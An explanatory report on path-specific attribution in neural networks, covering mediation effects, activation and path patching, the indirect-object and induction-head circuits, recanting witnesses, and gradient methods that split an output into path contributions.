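# Path-specific attribution in neural networks: how it works, what it explains and whether it improves models

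## Networks as graphs of paths, and what total, direct and indirect effects leave out

Path-specific attribution measures how much each route through a neural network's computation contributes to the network's behaviour. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many small operations that feed into one another, so the same information usually reaches the output by several routes at once. Most attribution methods give one score to each input feature or internal part of the network, while path-specific methods score a route from input to output, or a chosen set of routes. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained model does from its internal calculations. Much of their vocabulary comes from the statistics of cause and effect, where researchers ask, for instance, by which route a drug helps a patient.

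### Nodes, edges and paths

A computational graph is a drawing of a network's calculation. Its nodes are operations, and its directed edges are the values that one operation passes on to another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, work with a small example of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to whatever it received:

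$$A = x + f_0(x), \qquad G(x) = A + f_1(A)$$

A path is an unbroken chain of edges from input to output, and this network has four. The input can go straight to the output, through $f_0$ alone, through $f_1$ alone, or through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. The paths become visible if one substitutes $A$ into the second equation and gives every copy of the input its own label:

$$G = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1(x_2 + f_0(x_3))$$

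If $f_1$ is linear, the last term splits in two and the output is a sum over the four paths. If $f_1$ is nonlinear, the paths that start at $x_2$ and $x_3$ merge inside it, and much of the disagreement among methods arises because there is no single right way to divide the result between them.

An analyst can draw the same calculation as a coarser or finer graph. The nodes are called components, and each can be a whole layer, a single neuron or something in between. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that some components are already part of the network, while finding others, such as learned features that spread over many neurons, requires an extra model. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour.

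Most of the work on paths concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, is a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

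Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions, and it has three inputs. It computes a query at the position that receives information, and a key and a value at every position up to that one. The match between query and key determines how strongly the head attends to a position, and the value determines what it copies from there. An earlier component can therefore influence a head by changing where it attends or what it moves. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these into probabilities for the next token.

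Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the logits are a sum of one term per component plus one for the original token, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. That sum shows only what each component contributes directly to the logits. What a late head adds depends on what earlier components put into the stream, and tracing that dependence requires looking at paths instead of single components. For a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues expand the whole model into one path through each head plus a direct path from token to logits, which can hold only statistics about pairs of neighbouring words ("Barack" is often followed by "Obama").

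### How many paths there are

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth in networks where every block adds its result to its input, as transformer layers do. The signal either goes through each block or skips it, so $L$ blocks give $2^L$ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studied image classifiers of this kind, including one with 54 blocks and about $2 \times 10^{16}$ paths. Deleting single blocks from the trained network hardly changed its error, apart from a modest rise for the few blocks that shrink the image. Deleting a single layer from a 15-layer network without skips, which has only one path through its layers, reduced accuracy to chance.

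Veit and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient (the derivative that training uses to adjust the weights) came through paths of each length. More than 95% of the paths run through 19 to 35 blocks, but the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with each block it passes through. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. This gives some reason to hope that a small fraction of paths accounts for most of a particular output, though a path's share of the gradient is a different quantity from its share of an output.

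GPT-2 small is a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In every layer, a path can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP or skip it, which gives $13 \times 2 = 26$ choices. Over 12 layers, that makes $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths. Distinguishing whether a path enters a head by its query, key or value raises the count to about $3 \times 10^{22}$. Neither figure includes the choice of token positions. Paths through individual neurons can be even more numerous. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) put the number at about $10^{28}$ for a 12-layer MLP with 128 neurons per layer, a network small enough for them to analyse on a laptop.

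### Two other things called paths

The word has two further uses nearby, and both are easy to confuse with this one. Integrated Gradients, a common method for scoring input features, compares the actual input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, for example a black image, and adds up derivatives at all the points on the straight line between them:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

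That integration line is a series of inputs, such as a photograph gradually brightening from black, and does not pass through the network's nodes. Some methods use both kinds of path. For example, Liu and colleagues score a path through the network by integrating along such a line.

The other use concerns causal routes between facts in the world. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of hiring discrimination. An applicant's sex may influence the decision directly or through qualifications, and a court wants to know only about the direct route. Researchers who study path-specific fairness ask whether a sensitive attribute affects a decision by a route that law or ethics rules out. In these cases the graph is a hypothesis about society, and nobody can observe the same applicant as both a man and a woman. A neural network's graph is known exactly,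 and researchers can rerun the same sentence as often as they like with any internal value changed, so they can compute effects that social scientists must estimate under assumptions.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl's definitions still apply to neural networks. One of his examples is a contraceptive pill that doctors suspect of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis, so its direct effect would raise the risk while its indirect effect lowers it. The total effect combines the two.

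For a network, one needs a clean input $c$, whose behaviour is to be explained, and a counterfactual input $c'$, a contrasting one that supplies replacement values. Write $Y(c)$ for the output on the clean input, and $Y(c, M(c'))$ for the output when the network runs on $c$ but component $M$ has the value it would take on $c'$. Then:

- total effect $= Y(c) - Y(c')$
- direct effect, which goes around $M$ $= Y(c, M(c')) - Y(c')$
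- natural indirect effect (NIE) $= Y(c) - Y(c, M(c'))$
- pure indirect effect (PIE) $= Y(c', M(c)) - Y(c')$

The names follow *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for what they call the pure indirect effect, so the term is easy to misread when moving between the two literatures. In the naming used here, the direct effect and the NIE always add up to the total effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues stress that the residual stream carries information around every component of a transformer, so both terms are needed for each one.

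Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured these effects in language models to study gender bias. In one example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To find one neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it has with "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and kept the neuron at its "nurse" value. They then did the same with attention heads on a second set of sentences. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads matched the effect of changing all 144.

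Replacing a component's value in one run with its value from another is now called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that starts with two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the other and overwrites a chosen component's value with the saved one. The experimenter then checks how far the answer has moved between "Rome" and "Paris". A sweep repeats this for every component of interest.

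The exchange can go in either direction. Putting counterfactual values into the clean run ("noising") gives the NIE and tests whether the component is necessary. Putting clean values into the counterfactual run ("denoising") gives the PIE and tests whether the component is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and a variant of Pearl's aspirin example shows why. Suppose a patient recovers only with both a drug and aspirin, and takes aspirin only because the drug causes headaches. Taking the aspirin away from the treated patient prevents recovery, so the NIE through aspirin is the whole effect. Giving aspirin to the untreated patient does nothing, so the PIE is zero. If either of two routes is enough by itself, the pattern reverses, so noising one route changes nothing and denoising it restores the whole effect. The difference between the NIE and the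 PIE is the interaction effect, which depends on the activations in the rest of the network.

### What a net score hides

Interaction is one source of trouble, but scores can mislead even in a network that has none. Let an input $x$ reach the output by a direct path with weight +2, and by a path through a middle unit $m = x$ with weight −2:

$$y = 2x - 2m$$

Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 leaves $y$ at zero, so the total effect is zero even though both paths are active and each carries a signal of size 2. Splitting the total into direct (+2) and indirect (−2) effects exposes the cancellation here because the analyst happened to choose $m$ as the component. If all of $x$ instead first enters a unit $u$, which feeds two further units that push the output by +2 and −2, then patching $u$ in either direction leaves the output unchanged. Its NIE and PIE are therefore zero, as are the direct effect around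 it and the total effect. The indirect effect combines every path through $u$, so it doesn't show that two of them cancel.

Two paths that cancel on some inputs usually do not cancel on all of them. If the middle unit in the first network passes on only positive values, as many artificial neurons do, then $y$ is zero for every positive $x$ but equals $2x$ for every negative $x$. An analyst who tested only positive inputs would conclude that the output does not depend on $x$.

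Liu and colleagues found such a case in a small trained classifier of handwritten digits. They picked a first-layer neuron that is strongly active on images of a 3 but adds little to the score for "3". The neuron has 16,384 paths to each output. Along the paths to "3", large positive and large negative contributions nearly cancel. These contributions are about as large as those behind the neuron's strong net effects on the scores for "8" and "9". They chose the neuron because it looked suspicious, so the example shows that such cancellation occurs in trained networks, but not how common it is.

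### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on paths in language models comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averages 3.56, and the model gives the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. Their counterfactual sentences keep the grammar but contain three unrelated names, so no name repeats.

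They traced the behaviour backwards from the logits with path patching, which feeds the counterfactual input to chosen paths only, and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. In rough order of the flow of information:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | at the second "John", detect the earlier one and record its position |
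| Induction heads | 4 | produce the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | bring that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name movers | 3 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy the name to the output when the regular name movers are out of action |

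When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average value over the counterfactual sentences, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone keeps 87% of the model's performance. They acknowledged that they did not break down the MLP layers, although the model fails the task without them. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would hurt the circuit and the full model to different degrees, and found some that made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly all of the original logit difference.

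The IOI circuit is better treated as a well-studied hypothesis than as ground truth, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues still call it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model. It is also the most common benchmark for methods meant to locate behaviour. The number of heads in the circuit depends on the question being asked. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports that, by its own test of sufficiency, three of the four S-inhibition heads are enough.

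A single score per component doesn't show which paths the component's effect takes. For example, patching an S-inhibition head lowers the logit difference, but the size of the drop doesn't show whether the head writes to the answer directly or works through other heads. Wang and colleagues could tell because they patched only the edges from the S-inhibition heads to the queries of the name movers. This lowered the logit difference and shifted the name movers' attention back towards "John".

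## Path patching: measuring the effect carried by chosen paths

In this last experiment by Wang and colleagues, each S-inhibition head had two values in the same run. The name movers' queries received its value from the counterfactual sentence, and everything else that reads the residual stream received its value from the clean sentence. No single sentence could produce this mixed state. More than a decade before transformers existed, statisticians had worked out what such a state means and when it can be measured.

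### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

Suppose that $X$ affects $Z$, that both affect $W$, and that $Z$ and $W$ both affect $Y$. How much of the effect of $X$ on $Y$ travels along the single path $X \to Z \to W \to Y$? Holding $Z$ or $W$ constant is no help, since both have to change for the signal to get through. Pearl instead fixes some of the inputs to each equation. $W$ responds to the new value of $Z$ but to the old value of $X$, while $Y$ responds to the new value of $W$ but to the old value of $Z$. With $x^*$ as the old value of $X$, $x$ as the new one, and $z^*$ and $w^*$ as the values that go with $x^*$, the path-specific effect is

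$$f_Y\big(z^*,\ f_W(f_Z(x),\ x^*)\big) - f_Y(z^*, w^*)$$

Each function also depends on background factors specific to the individual, which the formula leaves out. The formula's first term is a nested counterfactual. It is the value $Y$ would take if $Z$ kept its old value while $W$ took the value it would have had if $Z$ alone had changed. $Z$ therefore has two different values within the same term.

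Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, showed that whether experiments can reveal the effect depends on this double appearance. Their example is the AIDS drug AZT. In their simplified model, it causes pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which are treated with painkillers. The headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, but the pneumonia affects it both directly and through the antibiotics. Suppose patients took AZT but only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. To compute AZT's effect on survival in this case, we would have to set the pneumonia to its AZT level where it harms the patient directly, and to its no-AZT level where it leads to antibiotics.

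Pneumonia is then what Avin and colleagues call a recanting witness, because it would have to take one value for the chosen path and another for the excluded one. A recanting witness is any variable, other than the starting one, that can be reached from the start along a chosen path and leads to the outcome along both a chosen path and an excluded one. The same question about painkillers has no recanting witness, since headaches have only one way to affect survival. In models without hidden common causes, experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness, so trials can answer the painkiller question but not the antibiotics question.

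The proof uses two imaginary populations that no trial can tell apart. In both, two-thirds of people have a symptom if untreated and one-third have it if treated. In the first population, treatment reverses everybody's state, so two-thirds lose the symptom and one-third acquire it. In the second, a third lose it, a third have it either way and a third never have it. Each person in a trial is either treated or untreated, so the measured rates are the same in both populations. Suppose the symptom affects an outcome by two routes. The outcome always occurs if at least one route carries the state of having the symptom, and occurs half the time otherwise. If one route carries each person's treated state and the other carries their untreated state, the outcome has probability 1 in the first population and 5/6 in the second.

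The trial does not show how the same person would respond to both treatments. Pearl notes that finding out would require testing the same patients twice, which is rarely feasible. Later theory has not solved this problem. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates mediation without nested counterfactuals so that future trials can test it, and proves that the two approaches remain closely related except where there is a recanting witness.

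A researcher can run a neural network on both inputs, save every node's value from each run, and pass each later node whichever value it should receive. A path-specific effect inside a network is therefore always computable, even though the routes around every component create recanting witnesses throughout a transformer, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out. However, the effect describes a state in which different parts of the network respond to different inputs.

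The confusion over the names of these effects goes back to 1992, when Robins and Greenland introduced "pure" effects. Pearl kept the definition but changed the word to "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses both words, distinguishing a "pure natural" indirect effect, which corresponds to the PIE here, from a "total natural" one, which corresponds to the NIE. This report continues to use NIE for the effect of noising a component and PIE for the effect of denoising it.

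### From a sender head to a receiver head

Suppose that component A affects the output C and that component B seems to be involved. A might work only through B, or it might write to C directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that patching components cannot distinguish these two arrangements. Patching only the edge from A to C can, because it has an effect only if A writes to C directly.

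Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to test links of this kind. They choose a sender head and one or more receivers. A receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean sentence and save its activations.
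3. Run it on the clean sentence again, with the sender set to its counterfactual value and every other head frozen at its clean value. MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute as usual. Record what the receivers would now get.
4. Run it on the clean sentence once more, changing only the receivers, which get the values from run 3. All later layers respond normally.

The score is the change in logit difference between run 4 and the ordinary clean run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Freezing the heads in run 3 removes every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head, but leaves routes through MLP layers open, so "direct" here means "not through another head". After the receiver, the signal may take any route to the logits. The score therefore measures the combined effect of all paths that share the link from sender to receiver, and a researcher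 who wants to isolate a single path has to specify more of the route.

The search for the IOI circuit started at the logits and worked backwards, using each group of heads it found as the receivers for the next round. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Receiver | Senders with a marked effect |
|---|---|
| Logits | 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (name movers); 10.7 and 11.10 (negative name movers) |
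| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (S-inhibition heads) |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1 and 3.0 (duplicate-token heads); two induction heads |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 (less clear-cut heads of the same two kinds); 0.1 and 3.0 again |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2 and 4.11 (previous-token heads) |

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 appear twice. They help the model give the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values but hurt its performance through those heads' keys. A single score per head would have combined these opposing effects.

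The S-inhibition heads might pass on the repeated name itself ("John") or the position where it first occurred, and either would help the name movers avoid that name. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching to replace the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position signal reduced it to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name, and reversing both reduced it to −3.16. Position therefore had more than twice the effect of the name. Path patching alone could not have shown this, because its counterfactual sentences removed both signals together.

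Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patching, such as patching the whole residual stream at each layer, and using path patching last, to test which components interact. Other researchers have automated the backward search. *APP* (2025) describes a procedure that scores every earlier head as a sender and keeps those that pass two thresholds, which are stricter for heads further from the receiver. The heads it keeps become the next receivers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used a similar search to study how models track which object is in which box. In CodeLlama-13B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, the search returned four groups with 106 heads in total for sentences that describe the boxes' contents, and 118 for sentences about putting something into a box. Circuits of that size are hard to describe head by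 head, which Wang and colleagues could do for their circuit of 26 heads.

Some links are concentrated in far fewer components. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studies how Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, prepares a rhyme. Information about the rhyme has to get from the last word of one line to the line break after it, where it can influence the next line. Patching this route through only five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, 90% of the effect of overwriting the whole residual stream. Patching 10 or 15 heads had a smaller effect. Since adding paths does not always increase the effect, a researcher who adds heads only until the score stops rising may miss others that matter.

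The term "path patching" now covers measurements that differ in which components they freeze. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a "total-effect" version that leaves the other components unfrozen. Its score includes every route by which one head affects another, so a high score doesn't establish that the two communicate directly. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking what each experiment froze.

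### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method in 2023 from single links to any set of complete paths from input to output. A hypothesis lists the paths that supposedly matter for a behaviour on some set of inputs. These paths receive the clean input and all the others receive the counterfactual one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. The researchers measure Pearl's path-specific effect, but send the change along the paths that should not matter rather than the paths of interest.

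To give each path its own input, they copy parts of the graph. Wherever several nodes read the same value, a procedure called Treeify gives each reader its own copy of everything upstream. The result is a tree with one copy of the input for each path, and it computes the same function as the original network as long as all the copies agree. Take their two-layer example, $Y = f_1(A) + A$ with $A = f_0(x) + x$, and choose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(u) = u^2$. The tree is then

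$$Y = (2x_3 + x_2)^2 + 2x_1 + x_0$$

Let the clean input be 1 and the counterfactual input 0. The clean output is $3^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$, the counterfactual output is 0, and the total effect is 12. Patching one path at a time in the clean run gives:

| Path that receives the counterfactual input | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$: through $f_0$, then $f_1$ | 4 | 8 |
| $x_2$: through $f_1$ only | 7 | 5 |
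| $x_1$: through $f_0$ only | 10 | 2 |
| $x_0$: straight to the output | 11 | 1 |

In the first row, $A$ is a recanting witness because it equals 1 where it enters $f_1$ and 3 where it goes straight to the output. The scores also give more detail than a component score. Replacing $f_0$'s value everywhere lowers the output by 10, of which 8 comes from the path through $f_1$ and 2 from the path that bypasses it. But single-path scores can't be read as shares of the total effect. The four drops add up to 16, although the total effect is only 12. Restoring one path at a time in the counterfactual run raises the output by 4, 1, 2 and 1, which adds up to 8.

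For that reason, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a set of paths as a whole. Write $G(c)$ for the model's output on a clean input $c$, and $G_H(c, c')$ for its output when the important paths receive $c$ and the others receive the counterfactual input $c'$. The average unexplained effect (AUE) of a hypothesis $H$ is

$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(c),\, G_H(c, c')\big)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is some measure of how different two outputs are, such as the absolute difference between two numbers. For probabilities it is often the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The strictest test would require $\delta$ to be zero for every pair of inputs, but in real networks only hypotheses that include nearly everything, or cover very few inputs, would pass. The average total effect (ATE) is the same average when every path receives the counterfactual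 input, and

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}}{\text{ATE}}$$

In the example, the claim that only the two paths through $f_1$ matter gives an output of 9, so the unexplained effect is 3 and the proportion explained is 75%. The claim that only the longest path matters gives an output of 4 and a proportion explained of 33%. The opposite claim, that every path except the longest matters, gives the same result. The proportion explained therefore measures how well a hypothesis reproduces the output. Like the single-path scores, it is not a share of the effect. It is negative when the patched output is further from the clean output than the counterfactual output is.

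All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input, because using a different one for each path can push the network into states it never normally reaches. For example, if three units compute the same function and a later node averages them, a shared counterfactual input produces an average that the network might produce in normal use, but three different inputs may not. Sharing also takes less computation, since each repeated term can be calculated once and reused. However, it means that two paths whose effects cancel on all the tested inputs count as unimportant together, even if each one matters separately. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider this correct, because they claim nothing about inputs outside the test set.

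### What induction heads read

Their main experiment concerns induction, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 gives "athan" a high probability. The standard explanation, from Elhage and colleagues, involves two attention heads. A previous-token head marks the position of "athan" as coming after "N". When "N" occurs again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the marked position and copies the token there.

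Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour this explanation covers in a small transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Head 0.0 acts mainly as a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured the change in the model's loss at each token. The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A score of 100% means that the loss stays the same at every token, and 0% means that it changes as much as it does when all the paths through the two induction heads, and no others, are cut, which is 0.702 per token on average.

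An induction head has three inputs, so the standard explanation makes three claims. The query reads only the current token, the value reads only the token to be copied, and the key reads only the output of the previous-token head. Testing one claim at a time, with the other two inputs left intact, explained 48.7%, 64.1% and about 53%. Testing all three together explained only 28.2%. They then refined the hypothesis three times:

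| Hypothesis | What it changes | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The standard explanation | 28.2% |
| Positional | Lets the induction heads also read the relevant tokens through all eight first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Long | Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Final | Lets the keys of head 1.5 also read the token to be copied | 73.5% |

The positional refinement accounts for several first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position. Their output from that position is another transformation of the same token, which the induction heads can learn to use alongside the original. The refinement raised the score for the value claim from 64.1% to 86.2% and for the query claim from 48.7% to 72.6%, but for the key claim only from 53.5% to 55.8%. The refined key claim also ruled out information from tokens further back, so its small gain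 suggested that those tokens matter. Allowing longer matches, in which two or three tokens recur before the copied one, recovered part of the difference.

For the last refinement, they looked at individual tokens to see where the hypothesis failed, a method they call path patching attribution. It keeps the sign of each change in loss, so it shows where the patched model does better as well as worse. One text mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then "Newport" again. The full model predicts "Folk", but the next word is "Jazz", so the patched model, which is worse at induction, has a lower loss there. Tokens such as "Newport" itself were more informative, because the patched model's loss rose on them simply because they had appeared before. They proposed that head 1.5 has a second role, which they call parroting, in which it raises the probability of words that have already occurred, whatever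 came before them, and especially of words that tend to recur.

Adding paths often raises a score of this kind, so the jump to 73.5% is weak evidence for parroting on its own. The earlier hypothesis's failures are better evidence. It left about a quarter of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps (0.219 against a baseline of 0.907), but more than half on less common tokens that had already occurred in the text (0.777 against 1.444). Head 1.5 also attends repeatedly to words like "Brazil" and "UFC" regardless of context. An Alignment Forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, had similarly found, using a related method, that the induction heads of a small model use information from a variety of paths. Although the model here has only 16 heads, even the final hypothesis leaves more than a quarter of the effect unexplained.

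### Number ranges in GPT-2

Their other experiment uses GPT-2 small and prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100 in place of 40. The model tends to continue with a larger number, though not a hugely larger one, and it favours round numbers. Only attention heads can move information about the number to the last token, the hyphen, and the goal is to find which heads do so.

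They patched each of the 144 heads in turn, using the same prompt with a different number as the counterfactual. They then built a hypothesis by adding heads in order of effect size. Two heads, 9.1 and 8.8, recovered 72.8% of the effect, and eight heads recovered 98.0%. This is far sparser than the result for induction, but the two are hard to compare because this hypothesis consists of heads rather than particular routes between them, and the prompts differ only in one number.

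The explanation is sparse partly because of the choice of counterfactual. The researchers also tried adding random noise to the input, as some earlier studies had done. The model normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Sending the noisy input through head 5.6 reduced this to 82.5%, and through head 6.1 to 83.9%. Swapping in a different number instead left the rate almost unchanged for both heads (88.0% and 88.3%). The researchers suggest that these heads help the model detect that there is a number before the hyphen, regardless of its value. A counterfactual prompt that also contains a number preserves that information, so the heads drop out of the explanation. This is appropriate for studying how GPT-2 chooses the upper end of a range, but not for studying why it produces a number at all.

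### Why a sufficient set of paths may be incomplete

The proportion explained comes from noising everything outside a chosen set, so it tests whether the set is sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show the limits of this test with an example in which five identical units each detect some feature and the network's output follows the majority. A hypothesis that includes any three units explains 100% of the behaviour, because the other two can't change the majority, whatever counterfactual input they receive. There are ten ways to choose three of the five units, so ten different hypotheses do this, and each omits two units that contribute in the same way as the other three.

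Real networks needn't contain an exact vote for this to happen. If several correlated signals feed into a function that levels off at high and low values, a subset of them can be enough to push it to either end. A small set of paths then scores almost as well as the full set, and researchers, who usually prefer simple explanations, tend to choose the small one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about activation patching. An experiment may show that a set of components is enough to change a behaviour, but researchers often describe that set as *the* mechanism, which would also require it to be necessary and unique. The paper endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test in both directions as a practical step towards supporting the stronger claim.

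Denoising and noising can also call for different sets of paths, because denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, while noising everything else finds the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score for "Prize". In a run on random words, restoring the links from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring the answer back, because everything downstream follows from them. In a run on the real phrase, an experimenter who noises everything else has to protect those two links and also the one from the head to the neuron.

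A low unexplained effect on the test set is no evidence about other inputs either, and an average can hide failures within the test set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn against comparing only the average loss before and after patching, since increases on some examples can offset decreases on others. They recommend measures in which changes cannot cancel, such as the average KL divergence, and suggest using the largest unexplained effect instead of the average where rare failures matter.

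Wang and colleagues had tested completeness separately, by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the two. If a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough, a hypothesis that includes only one of them passes the faithfulness test. It fails the completeness test because the full model can still use the other circuit when the first is removed. The number of subsets to remove grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so they could only try a sample. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, was more faithful than their own 26-head circuit, coming within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference compared with 0.46. But removing random sets of heads, or whole groups, quickly showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

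## Gradient methods that split an output exactly into path contributions

In the small two-layer network, patching or restoring one path at a time gave scores that did not add up to the total effect. Both procedures swap the whole input at once, so a path's score depends on what the other paths carry during the swap. Gradient methods instead move the input from one value to the other in very small steps. Within a small enough step, the paths' effects add, so summing each path's effects over all the steps gives scores that add up to the total effect.

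### From one integral to a sum over paths

The starting point is Integrated Gradients, the method for scoring input features that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. Let the input move along the integration line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. At each point, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

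Integrating the left side over the line gives the total change in output, $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right side gives one term per input feature, which is that feature's score. The scores therefore add up to the change in output, a property called completeness. Completeness requires a continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, as ordinary networks are, and a line that does not run along a kink where the derivative is undefined.

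The gradient at the actual input can miss that input's contribution, because a network's output can level off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The gradient at 2 is zero, so a score based on it is also zero. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 2 includes the rising part, so $x$ gets a score of 1.

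The step to paths uses only the chain rule, by which the derivative of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths between them. Each path adds the product of the derivatives along its edges. Putting that sum inside the integral and taking out one term gives the contribution of path $p$, which starts at input $i_0$:

$$C_p = \int_0^1 (x_{i_0} - x'_{i_0}) \prod_{(j \to k)\, \in\, p} \frac{\partial k}{\partial j}\; d\alpha$$

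Each derivative is evaluated at the current point on the integration line. In the network from the previous section, $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(u) = u^2$, and the input goes from 0 to 1. At $x = \alpha$, the second layer receives $A = 3\alpha$, so its derivative is $2A = 6\alpha$.

| Path | Product of derivatives | Contribution | Drop when patched | Gain when restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through $f_0$, then $f_1$ | $2 \times 6\alpha$ | 6 | 8 | 4 |
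| Through $f_1$ only | $6\alpha$ | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Through $f_0$ only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Straight to the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | | 12 | 16 | 8 |

The last three columns differ because of a single term. The square $(2x_3 + x_2)^2$ expands to $4x_3^2 + 4x_3x_2 + x_2^2$, and the middle term requires both paths. Patching attributes all of it to each path, restoring attributes none of it to either, and the integral attributes half to each.

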